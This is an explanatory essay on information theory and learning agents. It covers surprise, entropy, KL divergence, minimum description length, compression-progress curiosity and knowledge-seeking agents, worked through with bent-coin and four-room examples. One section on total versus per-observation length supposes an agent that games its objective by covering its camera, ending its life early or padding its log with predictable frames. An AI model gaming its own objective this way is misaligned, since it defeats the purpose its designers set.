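# Do agents that minimise surprise seek out familiar data? Description length, free energy and learning agents

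## Surprise, code length and world models

In information theory, the surprise of an observation measures how improbable it is under some model. Engineers train language models by lowering their average surprise on text, and the free-energy principle, an influential theory in neuroscience, holds that living things act so as to keep their own surprise low. An agent that predicts its sensory input and can also choose where to go can lower its surprise either by improving its predictions or by going where they are already good.

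Suppose a robot patrols an office building and predicts each camera image before it arrives. It has travelled the main corridor thousands of times and predicts it almost perfectly, but it has never entered the workshop upstairs. If its only goal is to predict well, should it stay in the corridor? For some agents the answer is yes, but "predicts well" could refer to several properties of the corridor, and the answer depends on which of them the agent's objective measures and over what period. Distinguishing these properties takes a little information theory, nearly all of which can be illustrated with a bent coin.

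### Surprise in bits

A world model is a learned probability distribution over what the agent will observe, given its past and its actions. The robot's world model assigns a probability to each possible next image, given the images so far and the latest command to its wheels. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, write such a model as a joint distribution over observations, cues that help to predict them (such as the agent's last action), and hidden features of the environment that may change abruptly. They do not assume that the environment works this way, and the model can be wrong.

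P is the true distribution and Q is the model's. The surprise of an observation x is −log₂ Q(x), in bits. An observation has 0 bits of surprise if the model assigns it probability 1, 1 bit if it assigns one half, and 2 bits if it assigns one quarter. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and Q matches P, heads has 0.152 bits of surprise and tails has 3.322.

Entropy is the average surprise that remains when the model is exactly right:

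H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

For the bent coin this is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per flip. Learning more about the coin's bias will not lower it.

Cross-entropy is the average surprise when the data come from P but the predictions come from Q, or −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x). Someone who thinks the bent coin is fair gives each outcome probability one half, so every flip carries 1 bit of surprise. The excess over the entropy, here 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, is the KL divergence of the model from the truth (named after Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it). Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, describe it as the average number of extra bits that result from using the wrong predictor. It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value. If someone expects 90% heads from a fair coin, the average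 surprise is 1.737 bits per flip and the divergence is 0.737 bits, because tails come up half the time and carry 3.322 bits each.

So average surprise always splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence

The entropy depends on the data alone. The KL divergence depends on the fit between the data and the model.

Researchers also use "surprise" in other senses. Modirshanechi and colleagues count 18 mathematical definitions and sort them into four kinds, some of which measure how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. For example, if someone has watched a fair coin being flipped for years, each new flip still carries 1 bit of surprise in the sense used here but hardly changes their beliefs about the coin.

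### Why probabilities and code lengths are interchangeable

A bit is also a unit of storage, and the two meanings agree exactly. A series of symbols can be written as 0s and 1s, without commas, and still be recovered if no symbol's codeword is the beginning of another's. For example, the symbols a, b and c can have the codewords 0, 10 and 11. Once 0 is assigned to a, every other codeword must start with 1, so a one-bit codeword uses up half of the available space. A two-bit codeword uses up a quarter, and a codeword of length L uses up a share of 2 to the power −L. These shares cannot add up to more than one (the Kraft inequality). In this code they add up to exactly one, so they form a probability distribution in which a, b and c have probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼.

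The correspondence also runs from distributions to codes. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that for any distribution Q, there is a code that uses −log₂ Q(x) bits for x, rounded up to a whole number. Apart from the rounding, this code length is the surprise of x under Q. If the data follow Q, no other code is shorter on average.

Encoding many flips of the bent coin together can bring the average code length close to 0.469 bits per flip, even though each codeword needs at least one whole bit. If one codeword covers two flips, with the shortest codeword going to two heads, the average is 0.645 bits per flip. With three flips to a codeword, it is 0.533. For a long sequence encoded as a whole, rounding up to a whole number of bits adds at most one bit in total, which is why researchers ignore it.

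All this holds only if the code is fixed before the data arrive. Grünwald points out that after seeing a sequence, one can always agree to write it as "1". With a code chosen in advance, the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a sequence of fair coin flips is below one in a million.

### Choosing a model for fixed data

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, uses this to choose between models. Grünwald and Roos (2019) state the principle in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* as the idea that the shortest description of a set of data provides the best explanation of it. In its simplest form, the description has two parts and a total length of L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis H and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D with the help of H.

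Suppose a coin has come up heads in 900 of 1,000 flips. Coding the flips as if the coin were fair takes 1,000 bits. Coding them as if it had a 90% chance of heads takes 469 bits, plus about 10 to say which of the 1,001 possible head counts occurred. The total is 479 bits, so the biased coin gives a much shorter code. With 6 heads in 10 flips, the fair coin gives the shorter code. Assuming a 60% chance of heads reduces the data from 10 bits to 9.7, but stating the count takes another 3.5 bits. The principle thus guards against overfitting, the habit of explaining accidents in the data as if they were laws.

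A code can also account for the model without stating it. A prequential code predicts each item from the items before it, and the sender and receiver update the same model in step. For a coin, Grünwald and Roos suggest estimating the chance of heads as if half a head and half a tail had already occurred. If the coin keeps landing heads, the successive flips get probabilities ½, ¾ and ⅚, and take 1 bit, 0.415 bits and 0.263 bits. The early flips take more bits because the model is still learning the coin's bias, and these extra bits take the place of a separate description of the model. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, show that the usual training score of a language model, its summed surprise at each next token (a word or piece of a word), is exactly a code length of this kind.

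In all of this, the data are given. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption unusually clear. In its set-up, Alice sends Bob the labels of a collection of inputs, such as images. Nobody chooses the inputs, and Bob already has them, so the bits needed to send them don't count.

### When the agent also chooses the data

The robot does choose its images. If action a leads to observations with distribution Pₐ, and the model predicts Qₐ, the expected cost of taking it is

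H(Pₐ) + KL(Pₐ ‖ Qₐ)

When the data are fixed, the learner cannot change the entropy, so only a better model can lower the total. An agent that chooses its actions can change both terms without improving its model, as the robot can by turning back at the stairs.

The minimum description length principle compares descriptions of a single set of data. It doesn't determine whether one set of data is better to have than another, so it doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to stay in the corridor. Similarly, wanting the shortest faithful account of a war doesn't give a historian a reason to wish the war had been shorter. The agent has a reason to stay only if we also assume that it judges its actions by description length, and that assumption needs its own defence.

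Acting also changes what counts as evidence. Ortega and Braun observe that a predictor which generates some of the symbols must not learn from those symbols as if the world had produced them. The robot can learn what lies to its left from the image it receives after turning, but not from its decision to turn. They therefore treat actions as interventions, in the causal sense, and use observations to update the model by Bayes' rule as usual.

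### Familiar, predictable and preferred data

Data are familiar when the agent's model of them is nearly right, so the KL divergence is small. They are predictable when they contain little randomness, so the entropy is low, whether or not the agent has learned them yet. They are preferred when the agent wants them. Confusing the three does little harm in ordinary speech, but it leads to bad arguments about agents that minimise surprise.

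A commuter's walk home is familiar because she knows how often the lights are red and how often the neighbour's dog barks, even though she can't predict either tonight. A printed train timetable is predictable because the same trains leave at the same minutes every weekday. A hot bath on a cold day, an example from Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), is preferred data. The bath is pleasant because it brings the body's temperature sensors to values the bather is built to prefer, and it would be pleasant however well or badly the bather had predicted it.

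Data can be familiar or predictable without being both. A coin known to be fair is familiar, but its tosses are unpredictable. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that however many tosses we watch, we will never be more or less than 50% certain that the next will be heads. A timetable is predictable but unfamiliar to a visitor who hasn't read it yet. The departures look haphazard from the platform, but reading the board once permanently removes the visitor's doubt about them.

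Average surprise does not tell these cases apart, as the coins show:

| True coin | Model | Entropy | KL divergence | Cost per flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% heads | 90% heads | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Fair | Fair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% heads | Fair | 0.469 | 0.531 | 1 |
| Always heads | Fair | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four rows need 1 bit per flip, but for different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give an everyday example of the difference in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Someone who knows no Swahili and must guess whether "kichwa" means head or tail is just as unsure as someone calling a coin toss, but a dictionary helps only with the word. They call doubt about the toss aleatoric (from the Latin for dice) and doubt about the word epistemic, which means that more information can remove it.

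The difference starts to matter once the agent counts surprise more than one step ahead. Suppose it can choose between the bent coin, which it knows, and the coin that always lands heads, about which it knows nothing. On the next flip, the bent coin has the lower expected surprise, 0.469 bits against 1. But if the agent learns by the running estimate described above, the totals are about equal after four flips, and after a hundred the unfamiliar coin's total is about 4 bits against 47 for the bent coin. An agent that minimises surprise over a long life would therefore do much better to choose the unfamiliar coin, but it can't know this beforehand because, for all it knows, that coin is fair.

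Schmidhuber's two examples of boring data show why it also matters which term an agent minimises. One agent sits in the dark, where nothing changes, and the other faces a screen of white noise. Both streams soon become familiar, the noise once the model assigns equal probability to everything that might appear. An agent that minimises only the KL divergence would then have no reason to prefer either stream, while an agent that minimises total surprise would always choose the dark over the noise. Schmidhuber wants agents to seek neither, and proposes rewarding them for improvements in compression instead.

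Predictability also depends on what the model takes into account. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the coin example again to show that someone who knew the full physical state of the toss could predict the outcome better than chance, so what had looked like pure randomness would turn out to be ignorance. "Entropy" below therefore means entropy given what the agent can observe.

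### Policies, rewards and gradients

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions, without being shown the correct ones. It tries actions, receives a score, and shifts towards those that have brought higher scores over time.

The agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has observed. If a robot's policy gives turning back at the stairs a probability of 0.9, the robot will turn back there about nine times in ten. The policy is distinct from the world model, which predicts what will follow from an action but doesn't by itself determine which action the agent takes.

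The reward is the number the agent tries to accumulate. It can come from outside, as when the robot delivers a parcel, or the designer can compute it from the agent's own predictions. Schmidhuber rewards the agent for every bit that an improvement in its model saves in encoding past data. A designer could instead reward low surprise, which would make the robot behave very differently.

Gradient descent is the standard way to train the neural networks that serve as world models and policies. It calculates whether a small increase in each adjustable number in the network would raise or lower the error, moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. If a coin model gives heads a probability of 50% and heads comes up, the step raises that probability a little. Each step corrects the model using data it already has, which leaves open whether such training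 ever favours outputs that make later data easier to predict.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A derivation can prove that an agent with a certain objective must prefer familiar data, but it can't prove that anything in the world has that objective. Simulations show that an objective, a learning method and an environment together produce the behaviour, though the programmer chose all three. They also often expose an assumption that was implicit in the algebra. Laboratory experiments show what people or neurons do. They are weaker evidence of why, because different objectives can predict the same choice, and Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that under some conditions no experiment could separate certain measures of surprise. Engineers know the training objective of a machine-learning system exactly, so observing trained systems is the most direct test of what that objective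 leads to, provided one can rule out the architecture and the training data as the cause.

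## The argument that short descriptions favour familiar data

Suppose the robot logs every camera image, encoded with its current world model, and prefers whatever behaviour should give the shortest log. The log contains only images, since the robot already knows which commands it sent to its wheels.

The robot's policy π and the building together determine how probable each sequence of images is. If P_π is that distribution and Q is the model's, the expected length of the log over T steps is

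H(P_π) + KL(P_π ‖ Q)

This is the earlier sum for a single action, added up over the T steps and averaged over the histories the policy might lead to.

### Three ways to shorten the record

The robot can learn, which brings Q closer to P_π while the policy stays the same. It can keep Q fixed and spend its time where Q is already right. It can also go where the images have less entropy, or act to reduce their entropy. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) imagine an agent outdoors that loses sight of a goat and later builds a fence around it, which makes the goat's position vary less.

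Staying where Q is right is a preference for familiar data, and going where there is less entropy is a preference for predictable data. The two can conflict, as results from some image models show. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) tries to explain a result that had puzzled other researchers. Neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to CIFAR-10 itself. Networks trained on pictures of clothing did the same with handwritten digits. The effect appeared only when networks were trained on the more complicated collection and tested on the simpler one, and images with no variation at all got very high probabilities.

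They propose the identity above as the explanation. House numbers can have a larger KL divergence from the model than familiar photographs do, and still have so much less entropy that their total surprise is smaller. A robot with such a model that chose what to look at by minimising total surprise would turn from familiar photographs to house numbers, and would prefer a blank wall to either.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms separately, because entropy is hard to estimate for images. They also concede that poorly fitted networks may account for part of the effect. If the two collections had no possible images in common, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers zero probability, and their code would be infinitely long. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) tests the entropy explanation by adding noise to the unfamiliar images,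 which raises their entropy. The model's probabilities separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones badly with very little noise, but almost perfectly above a small threshold. The entropy explanation predicts this result, but noise also makes the images less like the training data, so the KL divergence may have risen too.

Learning and staying put can look the same in an agent's log, since both reduce the KL divergence it incurs. Little and Sommer (2011), in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, distinguish them with a measure called "missing information", which adds up the KL divergence for every action in every state, including states the agent never visits. One of their test worlds is a maze of 36 rooms with four moves in each, which gives the agent 144 distributions to learn. If an agent kept walking into the same wall, its surprise would soon fall to little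 more than the noise in its movements causes, but nearly all of the missing information would remain.

### What the agent can know before it acts

The robot can't calculate the true expected length of its log, because it doesn't know P_π. It has to score its plans with its own model, so what it can foresee depends on how that model represents uncertainty.

Suppose it has several hypotheses about the workshop upstairs, gives hypothesis θ a credence of w_θ, and predicts with the weighted average, Q = Σ w_θ P_θ. If θ is true, the next image costs H(P_θ) + KL(P_θ ‖ Q) on average. Averaging again over the hypotheses gives the cost that the robot itself expects:

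H(Q) = Σ w_θ H(P_θ) + Σ w_θ KL(P_θ ‖ Q)

The left-hand side is the predictive entropy. The sum of entropies is noise, which would remain even if the robot knew which hypothesis was true. The sum of divergences is the information about θ that the robot expects to get from the image. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, express the same quantity as the amount by which the agent expects the entropy of its credences to fall.

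An agent is about to see the flip of a bent coin, which it thinks is equally likely to land heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time. It predicts heads with probability one half, so it expects 1 bit of surprise. Of this, 0.469 bits are noise and 0.531 bits are information about which way the coin is bent. The expected surprise is also 1 bit for a coin known to be fair, where all of it is noise, and for a coin equally likely to have two heads or two tails, where all of it is information. An agent that minimises the expected surprise of the next flip is therefore indifferent between the three coins.

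Unfamiliarity therefore affects the robot's plans only through the information that the robot expects to gain. An agent that minimises its next surprise counts that information against a plan, although a curious agent would want it.

If an agent has only one hypothesis, the information term is zero whatever the truth is. Suppose an agent is certain that an untried coin lands heads 99% of the time, but the coin is in fact fair. The agent expects to need 0.081 bits per flip to describe the results, but will need 3.33 on average. Given a choice between this coin and the familiar bent coin at 0.469 bits, it picks the untried coin because it expects to need fewer bits. So an overconfident model can lead an agent to seek out unfamiliar data rather than avoid it.

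This matters in practice because gradient descent usually produces a single set of parameters, without credences. Rhinehart and colleagues wanted one of their policies to seek information about the parameters, but the exact calculation required too much computation. They instead used an ensemble of networks and treated disagreement among their predictions as a sign of uncertainty.

If an agent learns by trial and error instead of planning, and its reward is minus the surprise it actually experiences, the reward includes the KL divergence whether or not the model predicted it. Such an agent could learn to avoid a place without representing it as unfamiliar. But it would have to go there first, and if the model is also learning, each visit makes the place more familiar.

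### How the horizon changes the choice

The same split holds for a sequence of T observations. The expected total is the noise in all of them plus the information they jointly carry about θ. The noise can keep growing in proportion to T, but the information can't exceed the initial uncertainty about θ.

For a finite set of hypotheses, the proof is short. Q is a weighted average that includes w_θ P_θ, so the probability it assigns to any sequence is at least w_θ times the probability P_θ assigns. Taking logarithms shows that the agent's code is at most log₂(1/w_θ) bits longer than the code of someone who knew from the start that θ was true. If the robot starts with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses about the workshop and one of them is true, its code will be at most 10 bits longer than if it had known which one, however long it stays.

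A coin's bias can take any value between 0 and 1, so no finite list of hypotheses covers it. A standard result in information theory is that learning d smoothly varying parameters from T observations adds about (d/2) log₂ T bits to the description, plus a constant. This is roughly because T observations locate a parameter to within about 1/√T, and stating a number that precisely takes ½ log₂ T bits. When an agent has to learn the bias of a bent coin, the running estimate described earlier adds about 3 bits over 100 flips, or 0.03 bits per flip, and about 6 bits over 10,000 flips, or 0.0006 bits per flip. With a million parameters the total would be very large, but the average number of extra bits per observation would still shrink towards zero once T was far above a million.

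Over a long horizon, then, unfamiliarity adds almost nothing to the description length per step, but noise still adds just as much. An agent that looks far enough ahead will still prefer predictable data, but it has almost no reason to care whether the data are familiar at the start.

The result holds only if the agent's hypotheses include the truth or something close to it. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which builds a practical version of the theoretical agent AIXI, states the same condition. An agent that averages over many models of its environment predicts well if at least one of them is good. Otherwise, the KL divergence does not shrink to zero. Schmidhuber mentions the decimal digits of π, which a short program can compute but which look random to any simple statistical learner. A learner that could only count how often each digit occurs would need log₂ 10, or about 3.32,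 bits for every digit, however many it had seen, so a room that displayed the digits of π would be no better for it than a room full of noise.

### Four rooms

In a small example of this trade-off, an agent must choose one of four rooms and stay there for T steps. Each room produces one binary observation per step.

- Room A contains the bent coin, which the agent knows lands heads 90% of the time.
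- Room B repeats a pattern of eight random bits. The agent knows that the pattern repeats but doesn't know the bits.
- Room C contains a coin that the agent knows to be fair.
- Room D is silent, so the observation is always 0, and the agent knows this too.

In room B the first eight observations cost 1 bit each and the rest cost nothing. The expected totals in bits are:

| Steps | Room A | Room B | Room C | Room D |
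|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 17 | 7.97 | 8 | 17 | 0 |
| 18 | 8.44 | 8 | 18 | 0 |
| 100 | 46.9 | 8 | 100 | 0 |

Room A beats room B for stays of up to 17 steps, and room B beats room A for longer stays. If the robot's corridor is room A and the workshop is room B, the robot stays downstairs on a short shift and goes upstairs on a long one. Room C is as familiar as room A, but the agent never prefers it to A, because familiarity doesn't reduce the noise. Room D beats the others at every horizon. As the horizon grows, the average number of bits per step becomes nearly the same for B and D, because the 8 bits are spread over more steps, but D always has the lower total.

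Discounting has the same effect as a horizon. Many reinforcement learners multiply each later loss by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. The agent then prefers B to A if 1 − γ⁸ is below 0.469, which means γ must be above about 0.924.

This result depends heavily on the agent knowing the rule in room B in advance. Suppose instead that the agent thinks room B is equally likely to repeat an eight-bit pattern or to flip a fair coin. If it must commit to one room for 100 steps, its expected total surprise is 55 bits in B and 47 in A, so it chooses A. If it can leave B for A as soon as an observation breaks the pattern, the expected total for trying B first is about 31 bits. This is the average of 9 bits if the pattern is real and about 53 if it isn't and the agent has to go back to A. An agent that aims only to minimise surprise will therefore explore, provided that it has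 enough time left and can leave the room again.

### Whether the bits of the model count

Room B takes 8 bits under either kind of code. A two-part description uses them to state the pattern, after which the observations need no more bits, while a prequential code uses them to encode the first eight observations. A strict count would also include the bits needed to describe the learning algorithm, as Elmoznino and colleagues point out. But the agent uses the same algorithm in every room, so these bits cancel when it compares rooms.

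The agent behaves differently if the objective does not count the bits of the model. Suppose we score the agent at the end of its stay by how many bits its final model needs to encode everything it saw, which is roughly what a network's error on its own stored training data measures. Room B then scores zero, because the final model contains the pattern. The same is true of any unfamiliar data that the agent can learn, so room A loses its advantage even for short stays. A model with a large memory could also store the individual flips from rooms A and C. All four rooms would then score zero, and the agent would have no preference among them. Counting the bits of the model prevents this, just as it prevents us from choosing the biased-coin model because of 6 heads in 10 flips.

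Model bits can also strengthen the preference for the corridor. Suppose the bits used to store the model count towards the total the robot minimises, and the robot may delete parts of the model. If it never goes upstairs again, it doesn't need a model of the workshop, and it can save bits by deleting that part.

### Total length and length per observation

All four rooms deliver one observation per step for a fixed number of steps, so minimising the total description length also minimises the average. The two goals differ once the agent can choose how much to observe. A log with no images takes almost no bits, so an agent that minimised total length and could control its sensors would switch them off. It would also have a reason to end its own life early.

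Schmidhuber's agents must store their entire raw history, which he calls "holy". This prevents an agent from deleting what it has seen, but not from covering its camera lens.

Looking at new data can shorten the total description for an agent with limited computing time. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) distinguishes several things that can happen when a new object joins a partly compressed history. The object may be pure noise, it may have regularities of its own, or it may reveal a shorter description of the old history. For example, the robot may have logged a flickering corridor light as random for months, and then find a timer switch in the workshop that explains every flicker. An ideal compressor would already have found the regularity in the old data, so seeing the switch could save it next to nothing, but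 a compressor with limited computing time may need to see the switch to find the regularity.

Dividing by the number of observations removes the reason to switch off the camera, but it gives the agent a reason to add predictable observations. An agent that has to observe ten flips in room C can follow them with 90 steps in room D and lower its average from 1 bit to 0.1. It could also raise its frame rate. Successive frames would then be nearly identical, so each would take fewer bits to encode, even though the robot moved exactly as before.

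An agent's behaviour also depends on whether the code describes its observations or the world behind them. Rhinehart and colleagues compare three aims for their outdoor agent. An agent that minimises the entropy of its next observation looks for a spot where little varies, which they find unsatisfying because "it merely requires avoidance". One that minimises the entropy of its beliefs about the world has to find the goat. One that tries to keep its beliefs concentrated on the same few states over time also has a reason to build the fence. Covering the camera would satisfy an agent with the first aim, but would leave agents with the other two more uncertain about where the goat had gone.

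### Whether the model is frozen

The horizon result depends on learning. If the agent's predictions never change, the KL divergence is the same at every step, so a longer stay doesn't lower the average. Suppose the model in room B is frozen at 50% for each bit. The room then takes 1 bit per step forever, as room C does, and room A gives a shorter description at every horizon. Among agents that judge their actions by description length, those with frozen models have the strongest and most lasting reason to seek familiar data, so long as they have some way of detecting where their models are wrong. A frozen model with only one hypothesis can't be used to find this out, for the reason given above. The agents would have to find out from the surprise they actually experience.

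"Frozen" here has to mean that the predictions don't adapt to what the agent has seen, rather than that the parameters are fixed. Elmoznino and colleagues explain that a trained sequence model can work as a learning algorithm while its parameters stay fixed, because what it has inferred from the sequence is held in the activity of its hidden units, which changes with every new item. Such a model could pick up the pattern in room B after one or two repetitions without any gradient descent, and it would then have the same reason as any other learner to prefer B on a long stay. But they also found that current methods can produce learners that underfit their data or don't generalise to new tasks. A learner like that might miss the pattern in room B, and would then behave as if it were partly frozen.

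A frozen code can come from an agent's goals rather than its experience. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) uses such a code, so the data with short descriptions are the data the agent wants.

### Rewarding the saving

Schmidhuber's reward for improvements in compression can be written as

C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

where C is the number of bits that a compressor needs. He stresses that both compressors must run on the same data, namely the whole history so far. If they do, the entropy cancels. On a given kind of data, the old model costs the entropy plus its own KL divergence and the new model costs the same entropy plus a smaller divergence, so the reward is the fall in KL divergence. Without this rule, an agent could walk from room C to room D, watch its surprise fall from 1 bit to 0, and collect a reward though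 it had learned nothing.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use the same cancellation to explain why some detectors of unfamiliar images succeed. These detectors compare the model's probability for an image with that of a reference model, such as an ordinary image-compression program. The image's entropy lowers both probabilities, so the comparison mostly reflects how familiar the image is.

Suppose C counts the surprise of the history under the current model and leaves out the bits that describe the model. Schmidhuber's rewards over a lifetime then add up to the agent's total surprise as the data arrived, minus the surprise of the same data under its final model. The agent is therefore rewarded for the part of its surprise that it later learned to remove. Over 100 steps, the total is 46.9 − 46.9 = 0 bits in room A, 8 − 0 = 8 bits in room B, 100 − 100 = 0 bits in room C, and 0 bits in room D, where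 the agent was never surprised. So the agent chooses B.

Whether the model's own bits are counted matters more here than it did before. Schmidhuber's preferred measure is the length of the whole program that reproduces the history, and that program has to contain the pattern. An agent that already knows that room B repeats needs 8 bits to describe the room both before and after it has seen one full cycle of the pattern, so it makes no compression progress and gets no reward. An agent that treated the observations as fair coin flips would need 100 bits for 100 observations. If it then discovered the repetition, it could cut this to 8 bits plus a few for the rule, for a reward of nearly 92 bits. The agent is therefore rewarded for discovering a law, but not for filling in details under a law it already has. Schmidhuber's example of a discovery is gravity, which a very short piece of code can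 state and which shortens the description of every falling apple seen so far. Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that information gain and compression progress overlap a good deal but neither contains the other, partly because information gain usually leaves out the length of the model.

Schmidhuber reached this proposal in stages. In 1990 he rewarded prediction errors directly, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor would improve wherever it was doing badly. A year later he rewarded the predictor's improvement instead, because an agent that seeks errors can get stuck on noise. Researchers have since tested this problem with noisy televisions. In the later theory, he openly assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help the agent later on, and ignores the chance that curiosity will harm it.

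The agent also has to choose a room before it knows the reward, which it can calculate only after learning. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether it can predict future progress from its past progress. They track the length of the shortest program for a string as the permitted running time increases, and treat each drop as a breakthrough. They prove that the chance of another drop falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and they found the same trend in experiments on three simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation. How much progress the agent should expect also depends on its prior assumptions about which strings are likely. One of the priors they study predicts much more future progress than another from the same record. An agent in front of a screen of apparent noise could use results like these to decide when to give up, but it might give up too soon on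 the digits of π, which look random although a short program can generate them.

### Agents that seek knowledge

Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) describes agents whose only goal is to learn about their world. They need no teacher or external reward. One of them, which Aslanides and colleagues call the Shannon knowledge-seeking agent, takes surprise as its utility, so it seeks the surprise that the robot with the log was trying to avoid.

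This is a sensible way to seek knowledge if the world is deterministic. Every hypothesis then predicts each observation with certainty, so the noise term is zero and all the surprise the agent expects is information. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that such an agent's choices become optimal in the long run in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows a technical exception, where the agent can fail to explore properly if its probabilities add up to less than one.

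In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said that his first agent might mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter fixed this problem the same year in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) by defining an agent whose utility is the information gained about which hypothesis is true. They show that this agent doesn't count noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids traps from which it could never escape. In a gridworld demonstration called *Hooked on Noise*, it ignores a flashing tile that captures the surprise-seeking agents.

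Splitting each room's total over 100 steps into noise and information shows what each agent would choose:

| Room | Noise (bits) | Information (bits) | Total surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46.9 | 0 | 46.9 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that minimises surprise goes to room D, the agent that maximises surprise goes to room C, and the agent that maximises information goes to room B. If someone locks room D, the surprise minimiser also goes to room B, and an observer who saw only the choice of door could not tell it from the information maximiser. After the eighth step, the pattern holds no more information, so the information maximiser would have no reason to stay. If a new room opened with another pattern to learn, it would go there, while the surprise minimiser would stay in room B.

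## Codes that express goals or habits instead of expectations

Nearly all the codes so far have come from forecasts, but the Kraft inequality only limits how many codewords can be short. A designer can assign short codewords to anything, including an agent's goal states or its usual actions. An agent that minimises description length under such a code may behave very differently from the robot that stays in its corridor.

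### Turning a utility function into a code

A utility function assigns a number to each possible state of the world, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each state by its probability. In 2021, John Wentworth showed that every such agent can also be described as minimising the expected description length of the world under a fixed code.

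Give each state x the weight 2^u(x), where u(x) is its utility. Then divide every weight by their sum, Z, so that they add up to one and form a probability distribution M. The code that matches this distribution uses

−log₂ M(x) = log₂ Z − u(x)

bits for state x. Since log₂ Z is the same for every state, each unit of utility saves exactly one bit. The expected description length is log₂ Z minus the expected utility, so the action that maximises expected utility also minimises expected length.

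Suppose the robot has a parcel for the workshop upstairs. At the end of the day, the parcel can be in the corridor (utility 0), at the foot of the stairs (utility 1) or in the workshop (utility 3). The weights are 1, 2 and 8, which add up to 11, and log₂ 11 is 3.46. The last two columns show an invented forecast, based on the robot's past deliveries, and the code lengths that follow from it.

| Parcel's location | Utility | Weight | Goal code (bits) | Forecast | Forecast code (bits) |
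|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 1 | 3.46 | 90% | 0.15 |
| Foot of the stairs | 1 | 2 | 2.46 | 9% | 3.47 |
| Workshop | 3 | 8 | 0.46 | 1% | 6.64 |

The goal code also ranks gambles correctly, giving shorter expected descriptions to plans with higher expected utility. A plan with an even chance of delivering the parcel or leaving it in the corridor has an expected length of 1.96 bits and an expected utility of 1.5. A plan that is certain to leave the parcel at the foot of the stairs has a length of 2.46 bits and a utility of 1.

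The rate of one bit per unit of utility is arbitrary. With weights of 4^u(x), each unit would shorten the code by two bits and the agent would make the same choices. A constant sets this rate, and *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) describes it as a conversion factor between utility and information.

### Why the equivalence doesn't favour familiar data

Under the forecast code, the robot should leave the parcel in the corridor, as it usually does, but under the goal code it should take the parcel to the workshop, however rarely it has been there. The goal code depends only on the robot's utilities, not on its experience. In a reply to a reader, Wentworth explained that one distribution in his theorem is an outside observer's view of what will happen, and the other, M, represents the state the agent is steering the world towards. He said that neither is the agent's own world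 model.

The equivalence even covers an agent that wants to be surprised. Suppose the robot's utility for each outcome is the outcome's surprise under the forecast in the table. The weights are then one divided by the forecast probabilities, or 1.11, 11.1 and 100, and the code lengths are 6.66 bits for the corridor, 3.34 for the foot of the stairs and 0.17 for the workshop. This robot minimises description length by seeking surprise. So if we know that an agent minimises description length under some code, we can't tell whether it prefers familiar data unless we also know where the code came from.

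The two arguments coincide if a single distribution is both forecast and goal. *A conversion between utility and information* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) starts from such a distribution. Ortega and Braun require rewards to be real numbers, to add up over successive events, and to be higher for more probable events. They prove that the reward must then be a positive constant times the logarithm of the probability, so surprise counts as a loss. They also give the exponential formula for turning desirabilities into probabilities, twelve years before Wentworth's post.

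When their agent interacts with an environment, its expected reward falls by the entropy of its actions, the entropy of its observations, and the KL divergence between the true observations and its predictions. If this agent could choose between coins, it would have a reason to prefer familiar coins and predictable ones, because the consistency requirement means that it values whatever it expects.

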